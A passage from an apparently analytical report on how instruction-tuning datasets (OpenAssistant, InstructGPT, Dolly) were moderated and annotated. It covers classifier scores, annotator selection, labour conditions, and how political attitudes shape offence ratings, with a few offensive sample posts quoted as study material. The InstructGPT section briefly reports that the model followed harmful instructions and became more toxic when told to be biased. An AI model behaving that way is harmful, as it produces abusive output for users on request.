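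The averages show that the filter removed the right sort of message more often than chance would, but not how much it missed. For obscenity, the deleted messages have a total score of about 67 (3,422 × 0.01965) and the retained messages about 410 (71,359 × 0.00574), so about 86% of the total stayed in the dataset.

The average score of the retained messages does not show how many of them are obscene, so it would be wrong to conclude that the moderators missed 86% of the obscene messages. Detoxify gives even harmless text a score slightly above zero, and there are over 20 times as many retained messages as deleted ones. If all 71,359 retained messages were harmless and scored 0.00574 each, their scores would still total 410. The total would be the same if 357 of them were plainly obscene and scored 0.9 each, and the rest scored 0.00125 each.

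The average score does limit how many messages can have scored high. If the obscenity scores add up to 410, at most about 820 retained messages can have scored 0.5 or higher, because 820 × 0.5 is 410. The same calculation gives at most about 1,410 messages for general toxicity, or 2% of those retained, and about 170 for identity attacks. The true numbers may be much lower. These limits cover only what Detoxify would flag, so they exclude politely worded bigotry that it misses.

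A question in the dataset about monopsony in the labour market scored about 0.0002 for obscenity, far below the average for retained messages. If most harmless messages score about that low, a minority with higher scores must account for much of the 410. Some of these messages may be obscene, and others may be medical answers or film dialogue containing a swear word.

### Deletions for other reasons

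The average for deleted messages is also hard to interpret, because the project deleted many messages that were not toxic. By the same arithmetic as before, at most about 316 of the 3,422 deleted messages (9%) can have received a Detoxify toxicity score of 0.5 or higher, where a score below 0.5 means that a message is more likely harmless than toxic.

Deleting a message also removes everything below it, and Köpf and colleagues suggest poor grammar and factual errors as other reasons for deletion. The project also banned people who pasted in ChatGPT answers, and it deleted their contributions. ChatGPT's answers are usually courteous, so they would have lowered the average toxicity of the deleted messages. A comparison limited to messages that moderators deleted for hate or abuse would probably show a much wider gap.

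Köpf and colleagues also conclude from the low scores that a classifier like Detoxify cannot decide by itself which messages are unsuitable. This is right if "unsuitable" includes ungrammatical or false messages. But we can infer little from it about how well Detoxify would find hate speech, because the amount of hate speech in the deleted messages is unknown.

The check does not include a human reading of the retained messages, which is needed to count the unacceptable ones that remain and calculate the miss rate. Detoxify could reduce the amount of reading. Annotators could read every retained message that scores 0.5 or higher for toxicity (at most 1,410) and a random sample of the others to look for abuse that Detoxify missed.

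*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited a different dataset, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which annotators compared two answers from a model and chose the less harmful one. The auditors read about 4,200 of the conversations chosen as harmless and judged 43.7% of them harmful. Often, annotators had chosen these because the other answer was even worse. OpenAssistant's rate should be far lower, because people wrote most of its answers and reviewers could reject a bad one outright. Many of the Anthropic prompts were also deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, whereas OpenAssistant's guidelines discouraged prompts that the assistant could only refuse.

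### How far human labels and Detoxify agree

Köpf and colleagues also compared Detoxify's scores with the volunteers' labels on 115,153 messages. They calculated how strongly the labels for hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate" each correlated with each of Detoxify's six categories. They report that every label correlated with at least one category and every category with at least one label, which they take to suggest that the annotators and the classifier agree.

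This finding is modest, since three labels and six categories make 18 combinations and the description could be true with correlations in only six of them. The "not appropriate" label is also a poor test of toxicity because its definition concerns unclear requests.

Even a fairly high correlation would leave room for many misses. Suppose volunteers tag 10 of 1,000 messages as hate speech, Detoxify flags 10, and five messages are on both lists. The correlation is about 0.49, which looks respectable for a subjective label, yet each has missed half of what the other found. The correlation also can't show what both missed, and Detoxify may well share some blind spots with human reviewers because it learned from human ratings of online comments.

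In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) independently checked OpenAssistant's data with a different tool, OpenAI's Moderation API. It flagged 0.53% of the user turns and 0.45% of the assistant turns. By comparison, it flagged 0.04% of the answers in Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote, and 5.18% of the chatbot's turns in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. By this measure, OpenAssistant's volunteers produced fairly clean data, though less clean than the employees did.

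Zhao and colleagues count 46,283 OpenAssistant conversations with an average of 2.34 turns, so 0.45% is roughly 490 assistant turns. A message near the top of a tree may appear in several conversations, so the number of distinct answers could be smaller. But *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) warns that this tool may miss a good deal of unsafe text. Adding Detoxify raised the share of flagged user turns in WildChat from 6.05% to 10.46%, and when Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic.

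### Who gave the labels

The project surveyed its volunteers through Discord and received 270 answers, from about 2% of the 13,500 volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Köpf and colleagues note that active contributors were more likely to see the survey and reply. It is therefore doubtful that the figures represent all the volunteers, but they may better represent the people behind the labels, since active contributors gave more of them.

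A group of mostly young men could still reject overt abuse reliably. The risk of error is greater with contested remarks, such as a joke about women drivers, which some reviewers would tag and others would think harmless. If hardly any women review the joke, three approvals are weak evidence of how women would read it.

Köpf and colleagues also show that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and they expect these users' values and interests to be overrepresented in it. They did not measure the effect on the labels and leave that to further research.

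Each message needs three reviews from different people, so a volunteer who gives 10% of all the reviews in a language reviews 30% of the messages. If two of three votes settle whether a message is spam, that volunteer can change the result only when the other two reviewers disagree.

Harm tags gave a single reviewer more influence. One person's tag may have been enough to send a remark to the moderators, so a reviewer who tagged readily would have sent them many. When a heavy contributor who saw nothing wrong with sexist jokes reviewed one, only two other reviewers were left who might object. The moderators made the final decision, and because there were few of them, their views about what is hateful mattered more than any volunteer's.

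In the sample records that OpenAssistant publishes, each message has a code for its writer, so outside researchers can count how much each person wrote. The records do not identify reviewers, and they give only an average value and a number of reviews for each label. A hate speech value of 0.33 from three reviews means that one person applied the tag, but researchers cannot tell from the records whether the same reviewer applied most of the tags.

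### The remaining unsafe content and the final release

Köpf and colleagues warn that their system is "not infallible" and that the dataset may still contain unsafe content. They recommend their models for academic research only, and ask anyone who plans to use one in a product to study its safety and bias first.

The project also released the messages it had filtered out as spam, which is unusual. Researchers can see what the reviewers rejected and look for good data they threw away. They could also sort the messages by reason for rejection to find what share were deleted for abuse, which the Detoxify comparison does not show. The file needs careful handling, because a developer who added it to the training data by mistake would undo the moderation.

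OASST2, the successor, contains data up to 5 November 2023. It has 208,584 messages in total, of which 135,174 are in 13,854 finished trees. The file of rejected messages has grown to 19,296, and OpenAssistant names low quality and wrong language tags as frequent reasons for deletion. The full release also includes 3,089 trees with the status "halted by moderator". The platform could also assign this status automatically when too many people skipped a message, so not all of these trees are cases of abuse.

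OpenAssistant says that the file it recommends for training leaves out deleted messages, but the accompanying statistics count 4,376 of them, about 3% of the file. Each message has a field that records whether it was deleted, so developers can find and remove any that remain. LAION calls OASST2 the final published dataset, and OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant* describes the project as finished, so the original team is unlikely to issue a correction.

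Neither release seems to have a published human audit of its retained messages. Developers can still filter the data more strictly than the project did, because the messages come with their labels and most also have Detoxify scores. For example, they could drop every answer that even one reviewer tagged as hate speech, then read the remaining answers with high Detoxify scores.

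## InstructGPT and Dolly: selected annotators and written rules

Aya and OpenAssistant let almost anyone join and relied on other volunteers to catch bad material. For InstructGPT, an earlier project, OpenAI tested people's judgement before hiring them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors found through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote completions for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked the model's answers to many more. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the completions, then used the rankings to train it towards answers that people preferred.

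### The screening test

The test had four parts. In the first, candidates flagged the sensitive items in a set of prompts and completions, and the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with their own labels. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political text. This definition is much broader than abuse and close to Feinberg's category of offence.

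Next, candidates ranked several model completions of the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team that could cover many areas.

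The cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% on ranking and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. Ouyang and colleagues describe these cut-offs as soft, and they made the final choice of annotators subjectively from anonymised results.

The paper does not report what share of the items were sensitive, so it is unclear how hard the 75% threshold for flagging was to meet. If a fifth were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with the researchers 80% of the time and pass, but if half were, that candidate would score 50% and fail. The writing test is harder to pass by luck. It also measures whether a person can give a decent answer to a hostile prompt, which Aya and OpenAssistant never tested.

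### Whose sense of offence counted

It is circular to score candidates on contested remarks by whether they agree with the researchers. Suppose the flagging test has 40 items, of which 30 are clear, and every candidate agrees with the researchers on 27 of those. The other ten are remarks like "I hate boomers", which the researchers consider sensitive. Half of the candidates flag all ten, as the researchers would, and score 37 out of 40, or 92.5%. The other half flag none, score 27, or 67.5%, and probably aren't hired.

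The candidates were evenly split over whether to flag the remark about boomers, but everyone selected for the team would flag it. Agreement within the team would be high because selection had removed the people who disagreed, but anyone who measured it might conclude that the question was easy.

The published agreement rates do not show this happening. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers, without a screening test, to see whether people who had produced no training data would also prefer InstructGPT's answers. These unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened ones. If we ignore ties, random guessing between two answers gives 50% agreement, so these rates correspond to alphas of roughly 0.55 and 0.45.

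These rates come from judgements of overall quality, so the screened team may still have been more consistent about offensive text. But the paper gives no evidence that the test made labellers agree more, and the screened labellers agreed less on quality.

Unscreened labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as screened labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues also split the screened labellers into five groups and trained models to predict preferences, using data from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. So the preferences carried over to other contractors from the same sources. Neither check included the general public or the people targeted by a particular kind of text.

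Nineteen of the labellers answered a voluntary demographic survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Half were male and 44% female, about three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. Because so few replied, each nationality listed at 5% represents one person.

This group was international and much more balanced by gender than OpenAssistant's respondents. But OpenAI hired them partly because they flagged the same text as its own researchers, so their nationalities are weak evidence that Bangladeshi or Filipino views of offence reached the data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as their labellers', since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

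### Instructions that put helpfulness first

OpenAI also gave the labellers written rules, which changed during the project. At first, labellers had to say whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions that labellers could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output contained sexual content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice.

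The more consequential rule required labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. OpenAI reversed this order only for the final evaluations. A labeller who was very good at recognising racism could therefore still follow the instructions by writing a racist joke when a user asked for one.

Such requests were rare in the instruction data. Labellers marked 0.9% of its training prompts as sensitive, which would be about 115 of 12,725, compared with 6.9% of the prompts used for rankings. The project had selected labellers for a skill they seldom needed when writing completions.

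The finished model also followed harmful instructions. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction it was no less toxic. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The order of priorities, which stricter hiring would not have changed, probably explains much of this.

Peer review played little part in InstructGPT. To save money, OpenAI assigned only one contractor to each comparison in most cases, so nobody could see where a second contractor would have disagreed.

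### Dolly: employees with short guidelines

Databricks used employees it had already hired for other reasons. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that the company asked its 5,000 employees to contribute questions and answers, summaries and creative writing. In March and April 2023, they wrote about 15,000 prompt-response pairs in eight categories, seven of them from the InstructGPT paper.

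In the dataset's data card, Databricks lists two main prohibitions, both about where the text came from. Writers could not take information from the web, except from Wikipedia for some categories, and could not use generative AI. Databricks kept its guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, and it concedes that this may have reduced "rigorous compliance".

Halfway through, Databricks let employees answer questions that colleagues had written. They had to rephrase the question and choose only those they could expect to answer correctly. Some prompts therefore had a second reader, who could improve the wording or skip an unpleasant prompt. The data card does not describe any later check of the completions. Databricks later removed pairs whose prompt and completion were identical, which was a correction of form rather than content.

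Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* says that the Dolly dataset used to train the model contains no obscenity "to our knowledge" but may contain typos and factual errors. The automatic check by Zhao and colleagues supports the claim about obscenity. It flagged only about six of Dolly's answers, a smaller share than in OpenAssistant, even though OpenAssistant had reviewers and moderators.

The most likely reason is that people rarely write abuse in a task set by their employer. The same caution may have led them to avoid contested subjects altogether. A dataset with no hostile prompts has no toxic completions to filter out, but it also has no examples of a good reply to a bigoted question. The InstructGPT test was at least meant to find people who could write such replies.

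According to the model card, the data also reflects the interests and word choices of Databricks employees, who do not represent the world's population. Databricks did not select them for their views on offence, but a software company's staff is still a narrow group. The lack of obscenity is evidence that the data contains little overt abuse, but it is weaker evidence that the answers would not offend people unlike those employees.

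### An experiment with detailed rules

A company can set a standard for its data through the annotators it hires, but outsiders cannot read that standard. A project can instead write its standard down. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* introduced the distinction between recording annotators' own views and having them apply one fixed rule, and it includes a small experiment comparing the two approaches.

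Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly divided them into three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The set was deliberately difficult. Three earlier annotators had split two to one on every post, with the majority calling half of the posts hateful.

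One group of annotators said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. A second group had to set aside their feelings and decide whether the post met the criteria for hate speech in detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition, which required the post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

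| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no measurable difference. Annotators who had it tended to disagree about the same posts as annotators who gave their own opinion, which suggests that they relied on personal judgement. OpenAssistant's definition of hate speech was about as short, so its reviewers may have done the same. However, Davani and colleagues found that a definition narrowed differences between world regions, so short definitions may sometimes help.

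Detailed guidelines worked far better, even on posts chosen for disagreement. Unlike selection by agreement, they did not require replacing annotators because of their opinions. However, the experiment used short posts and annotators from one country, and a long completion about religion may raise questions that no guideline covers.

High agreement among annotators does not show that the rule they follow is right. If one project's guidelines list age as a protected characteristic and another's do not, the first project's annotators might unanimously reject "I hate boomers" while the second's unanimously accept it. Their agreement would not show whether the sentence is hate speech.

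The experiment's 93.7% agreement and kappa of 0.78 imply chance agreement of about 71%, which means that one label made up roughly 17% of the total and the other 83%. The earlier majority votes had split the posts evenly, so about a third of the posts must have changed labels, whichever label was more common. The other two groups' labels were nearly as lopsided, so the guidelines are not the only cause. But near-unanimous agreement on the new labels cannot show that they divide the posts better than the old ones did.

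The advantage of a written rule is that other people can examine it. A critic can point to the missing line about age, and the developer can add it or defend leaving it out. This is possible only if the company publishes the rule, which companies don't always do. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines that became public only through a whistleblower in 2021.

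A written rule also makes disagreement easier to act on, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Knowing which clause each annotator applied helps to tell which. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually record only the label, so the link between an item and the relevant guideline is lost. It proposes recording the guideline with the label. If a project later changed its rule on age, it could then find the pairs rejected under that rule and review only those.

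### The cost of reading abuse

OpenAI also paid for a separate kind of filtering while it was developing InstructGPT. In the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) describes how about three dozen employees of the outsourcing company Sama labelled examples of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, starting in November 2021. OpenAI used their labels to train a toxicity detector that it built into ChatGPT. The workers did not review instruction data, but their experience is relevant to any project that relies on human reviewers or automatic filters, because people have to label the examples used to train a filter.

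Accounts differ on how fast the workers had to go. Three employees said Sama expected 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or 2.2 to 3.6 minutes each. Sama said the figure was 70, or 7.7 minutes each. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes over four minutes, so workers at the faster pace would have had to skim the longest passages or make up the time elsewhere.

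OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which is 45 to 75 cents a passage at the pace the workers described, or about $1.61 at the pace Sama described. At those rates, reading all 138,844 original pairs in Aya once would cost between $62,000 and $223,000. Most instruction pairs are shorter than Sama's passages, which would lower the cost, but finding paid readers for 65 languages would raise it.

The workers received a small part of the fee. Perrigo found that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said the fee also covered its other costs. Röttger and colleagues paid at least £16 an hour for labelling tweets. The InstructGPT contractors were far more content. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, and most said they were glad to have done the work.

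All four Sama employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They said that counselling was rare and unhelpful, and that pressure to be productive made it hard to attend. Sama said that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, and had understood that workers could opt out and that their exposure would be capped. The interviews show that the harm was serious for some workers, but four accounts can't establish how common it was among three dozen people.

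Annotators still faced difficult decisions when they had written rules. One employee asked OpenAI whether an explicit story counted as sexual violence if the victim's consent became ambiguous. The document containing the question does not include a reply.

Reading ordinary instruction data should be much less distressing than the work of Sama's workers, who read toxic material all day because a detector needs many examples of it. If one pair in 730 were toxic, the rate in one of the illustrative cases for Aya, someone reading 150 to 250 pairs a shift would see a toxic one every three to five shifts. A system that sends every flagged item to the same few moderators, as OpenAssistant's did with harm tags, also concentrates exposure. Rotating moderators and letting them refuse a category would spread the exposure across more people but make moderation somewhat less consistent.

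Sama cancelled its contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot to collect images for OpenAI involved illegal categories of images. Most of the text labellers moved to jobs without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. Some labellers had told managers they needed the work to support their families.

### Paid annotation since 2022

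Sama announced in January 2023 that it would leave content moderation and text labelling. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, Perrigo's earlier investigation of Facebook's moderators in Kenya led to a lawsuit against the company and a successful vote to unionise.

Developers have meanwhile used models for some of the judging. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model revise its own harmful answers according to written principles, then use such principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. People still judged helpfulness. The Aya team similarly took its refusals from a model. Using models reduces how much abuse people must read, and a model can apply a long rule without tiring, but someone still has to choose the rule and check how the model interprets it.

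The people who remain increasingly rate model output or supply expert knowledge. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators, while the company said it would greatly expand its team of specialists. Annotators also continue to be exposed to abusive material. That same month, Bansal reported in the Guardian on contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini for pay starting at $16 an hour. One, a writer in Texas, had to review violent and sexual material, with about ten minutes for each task, although the job description had not mentioned moderation. The writer reported having anxiety and panic attacks and receiving no mental health support from the employer.

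## Political beliefs and offence: the Annotators with Attitudes study

Singh and colleagues cite a request to define "woke" as an example of text that offends only some annotators. The request has several reasonable answers, and a volunteer might have written any of these three completions.

| Completion | A possible objection |
|---|---|
| "Woke" means alert to racism and other social injustice. | A conservative reader may feel that this makes anyone who dislikes the label sound indifferent to injustice. |
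| "Woke" is a term for progressive views on race and gender, used mostly by people who think those views go too far. | A progressive reader may object to a definition that relies on critics' usage. A Black reader may object that it leaves out the word's origin in Black American speech. |
| "Woke" first meant alert to racial injustice. Many people now use it as an insult for progressive politics. | A conservative reader may object that "insult" makes reasonable criticism sound like abuse. |

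All three completions are grammatical and at least partly true, so a reviewer applying Aya's criteria could pass any of them. The reviewer could also reject the first two, because the criteria asked for a correct answer and each leaves out a common use of the word. Someone who had simply taken offence might sincerely give the same reason, and a thumbs down on Aya's platform would not have shown whether a reviewer was objecting to the politics. An editor could instead keep the third completion and change "as an insult for" to "to criticise".

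Singh and colleagues also mention political advertisements and campaign messages, which may offend annotators who oppose the cause. Suppose a user asks for a slogan for a candidate who wants less immigration, and the completion is "Vote Smith for secure borders and fair wages." An annotator who dislikes the policy may dislike the slogan, but it does what the user asked. Reviewers can check themselves by asking whether they would pass the equivalent slogan for the other side.

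A project could avoid the argument by dropping all partisan text, but it would lose harmless definitions and slogans along with any abuse. It would also ignore differences between issues. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) finds that some issues in election posts attract toxicity from both sides, and others mainly from one.

### Two experiments with American annotators

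To find out whether beliefs really affect ratings, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk. They published the work at a computational linguistics conference in 2022. Both experiments used three kinds of text:

- Anti-Black posts express racial prejudice, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".
- Posts in African American English use a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though other people speak them too. One begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off".
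- Vulgar posts contain swearing, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt".

In the first experiment, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of each kind. Sap and colleagues kept the kinds separate, so the anti-Black posts contained no swearing and the vulgar posts contained no slurs. Participants rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into one offensiveness score out of 5.

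Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. Two were about whether people should be free to say offensive things and whether hate speech harms the people it targets. The third was racist beliefs, measured with questions such as whether minorities had become too demanding about equal rights. The others were traditionalism, empathy, altruism and language purism, which is the belief that there is a correct way to use English.

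The second experiment was closer to an ordinary annotation project. Its 571 posts came from existing toxicity datasets and could combine vulgarity with either of the other categories. The researchers used 173 annotators and assigned each post to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. After they discarded work that failed an attention check, 3,171 ratings remained.

### The direction depends on the text

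The table gives the correlations between attitudes and offensiveness ratings in the first experiment. A positive figure means people who scored higher on the attitude tended to find the posts more offensive. A dash means the researchers found no statistically significant association.

| Attitude | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Vulgar posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | −0.374 | – | 0.171 |
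| Racist beliefs | −0.513 | – | – |
| Valuing free offensive speech | −0.394 | – | – |
| Belief in the harm of hate speech | 0.451 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.380 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.285 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.206 | – | 0.252 |
| Language purism | −0.154 | – | 0.106 |

Annotators who were more conservative found the anti-Black posts less offensive and the swearing more offensive, so neither political side was stricter about both. If a project replaced some of its liberal reviewers with conservatives, it would probably let more racial prejudice through and remove more swearing. The total number of rejections might hardly change, so a project that looked only at the total could miss the difference.

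The question's wording may have contributed to this reversal, since it asked how "toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive" a post was, and people use these words differently. In a pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people took "hateful" to mean mainly an attack or insult about someone's identity, while "offensive" also covered profanity. An annotator could therefore give a high rating to a joke about mosquito bites for being disrespectful without thinking it hateful. With separate questions about profanity and prejudice, a project could tell which one the annotator meant.

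### What a correlation of −0.374 means

Correlations range from −1 to 1. A correlation of −0.374 means that an annotator one standard deviation more conservative than average tends to rate the anti-Black posts 0.374 standard deviations lower. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with conservatism, about 14%. The share is 26% for racist beliefs, and 3% for conservatism in ratings of vulgar posts.

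If two annotators are picked at random and both measures follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the chance that the more conservative one gives the lower rating is 1/2 + arcsin(0.374)/π, or about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The chance that the one with stronger racist beliefs gives the lower rating is 67%. These tendencies are clear across hundreds of people, but they are of little use for predicting how a particular conservative will rate a post.

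They also understate how much people agreed. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Sap and colleagues report this gap as 0.301 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.86 points. An annotator one standard deviation more conservative than average would rate the posts about a third of a point lower, still above the middle of the scale. The kind of text mattered far more than who was rating it, since the anti-Black posts scored at least 2.4 standard deviations above the other two kinds.

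The project's cut-off determines whether a third of a point changes a decision. At a cut-off of 2.5, most annotators on both sides would reject these posts, but at 3.5, many decisions would depend on who reviewed the post.

The correlations also use each person's average rating over five posts, which smooths out reactions to individual posts. If people's ratings of any two anti-Black posts correlated at 0.5, the correlation between conservatism and the rating of a single post would be about −0.29. Reviewers decide on one item at a time, so this weaker correlation is closer to what a project would see.

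### Politics as a proxy for other beliefs

Conservatism and racist beliefs were themselves strongly correlated, at 0.703, so an apparent effect of politics could come from racial attitudes. A partial correlation estimates the link between two things while holding a third fixed. For conservatism and the offensiveness of anti-Black posts, with racist beliefs held fixed, it is

(−0.374 − 0.703 × (−0.513)) / √((1 − 0.703²)(1 − 0.513²)) ≈ −0.02

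which is practically zero. The reverse calculation, for racist beliefs with conservatism held fixed, gives −0.38. Among people with the same racial attitudes, then, conservatives and liberals rated the posts much alike. Traditionalism similarly accounts for most of the link between conservatism and disliking vulgar posts, which falls from 0.171 to about 0.05.

A project that wants varied reviewers would therefore learn more by asking a few questions about relevant attitudes than by asking how people vote. But part of the link between racist beliefs and offence ratings is close to circular. One anti-Black post complains about the lack of a white history month, and the attitude scale asks whether minorities get more respect than they deserve. Someone who agrees with the complaint is unlikely to find it offensive. The correlation confirms this but doesn't explain why the person holds either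 view.

### Dialect and false alarms

African American English creates the opposite problem, because reviewers may reject text that contains no abuse. In the first experiment, Sap and colleagues found no significant link between any attitude and how offensive people rated these posts. How racist people rated the posts was only weakly linked to their racist beliefs (0.089) and conservatism (0.076), and the link with conservatism narrowly missed significance.

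The links were clearer in the second experiment. Conservative annotators rated the dialect posts more offensive and more racist, and traditionalists rated them more offensive. Many of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, so the dialect may not have been the only cause. The largest difference was that conservatives gave considerably higher racism ratings to posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word, which some Black speakers use in a friendly way.

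This is usually explained by annotators who don't speak the dialect mistaking its ordinary features for hostility. Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate the posts as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which studied a different kind of text, found that annotators from outside the targeted group gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, but lower ratings to content about Asian people. Adding outsiders to a panel can therefore produce both false alarms and misses.

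Members of a group also disagree with one another, so one Black reviewer cannot determine how all Black readers would take a word. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation fails to reflect the variety of attitudes to reclaimed slurs within communities.

In instruction data, a false alarm would remove a prompt written in the user's own dialect, along with a good answer. If this happened often, the model would be trained on fewer examples of how those users write. Guidelines can tell reviewers not to reject a pair because of its dialect, but a general definition of toxicity may not be enough. Sap and colleagues point out that earlier research found bias against African American English even in some datasets whose annotators had worked from detailed definitions.

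### Whose ratings Perspective API resembles

Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, the automatic scorer that the Aya team later used to compare its models. They used it to score the 571 posts in October 2021 and divided the annotators into pairs of groups, such as men and women, or people above and below the average on an attitude scale. They then compared how closely the scores tracked each group's ratings.

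For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated with racism ratings at 0.29 for annotators high in racist beliefs and 0.17 for those low in them. For posts in African American English, the scores were closer to women's racism ratings than to men's, and closer to those of language purists and traditionalists than to those of other annotators. They were also slightly closer to white annotators' ratings than to Black annotators'. This difference and the one for racist beliefs both fell just short of statistical significance.

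The data do not quite support the researchers' conclusion that Perspective API underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts in a similar way to people with racist beliefs. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how high they are, so it would stay the same if Perspective API lowered every score by 0.2. A correlation of 0.29 is also weak, so Perspective API's scores did not follow either group's racism ratings closely.

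The case study made 80 comparisons, and 20 passed a lenient threshold, where about eight would be expected to pass by chance alone. Some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to tell which. Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot. It still gives developers a reason not to treat such a program as neutral when they use it to settle disagreements between reviewers, since it learned from the ratings of particular people.

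### Limits of the study

The researchers picked the 15 posts by hand and kept only clear cases of each category. This makes the categories easier to compare, but real data is less clear-cut, and five posts cannot represent all anti-Black text. The second experiment better reflects ordinary annotation, and it found weaker links between annotators' beliefs and their ratings of anti-Black posts. Racist beliefs were still linked to lower ratings, but conservatism had no significant link with them.

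The second experiment may have missed a real effect of politics. It had about a quarter as many annotators as the first, measured each attitude with a single question, and included only 113 anti-Black posts. The posts may also have been more blatant than "I don't like black doctors", leaving less room for disagreement. Neither explanation is established, so it is unclear whether −0.374 is typical of annotation projects.

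The participants were all American crowdworkers, and the way they were recruited could have affected the results. The researchers invited conservatives and people of colour in particular, and some versions of the invitation emphasised free speech or hate speech. Conservatives who sign up for a survey on free speech may hold stronger views about free speech than other conservatives.

Both experiments show an association but cannot establish cause. Attitudes may shape ratings, or another factor, such as where people grew up, may shape both. In the first experiment, participants rated the posts before answering the attitude questions, so the posts could have influenced their answers.

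The offensiveness score also combines the annotator's own offence with their judgement of whether others would be offended. An annotator who isn't offended by a post but thinks others would be might answer 1 and 5 and receive a score of 3. The two answers correlated at about 0.75 for anti-Black posts, so combining them is defensible, but the score does not measure only the annotator's own offence.

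### Later evidence on politics

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, studied political differences more directly. They collected ratings of 2,310 comments on American news videos on YouTube, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. In their pilot, 66% of the crowdworkers were Democrats and 23% were Republicans, so a random panel of three would contain no Republican about 46% of the time. For the main study, they therefore required ratings from at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents for each comment.

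The table shows how far the groups' labels agreed, using Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for two raters.

| Groups compared | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

On abortion, the disagreement follows political lines. Independents agreed moderately with Republicans, and neither group agreed with Democrats beyond chance. On guns, no two groups agreed, so the figures are harder to interpret and party cannot be the whole explanation. Kappa, like alpha, can also be close to zero because one label is rare.

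Republicans marked 94% of general comments containing one common swear word as offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats. This fits the pattern that Sap and colleagues found for vulgarity, though the difference is small. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to mark some comments without swearing as offensive. One comment that dismissed deaths from Covid-19 as fear-mongering was marked offensive by Democrats but not by Republicans.

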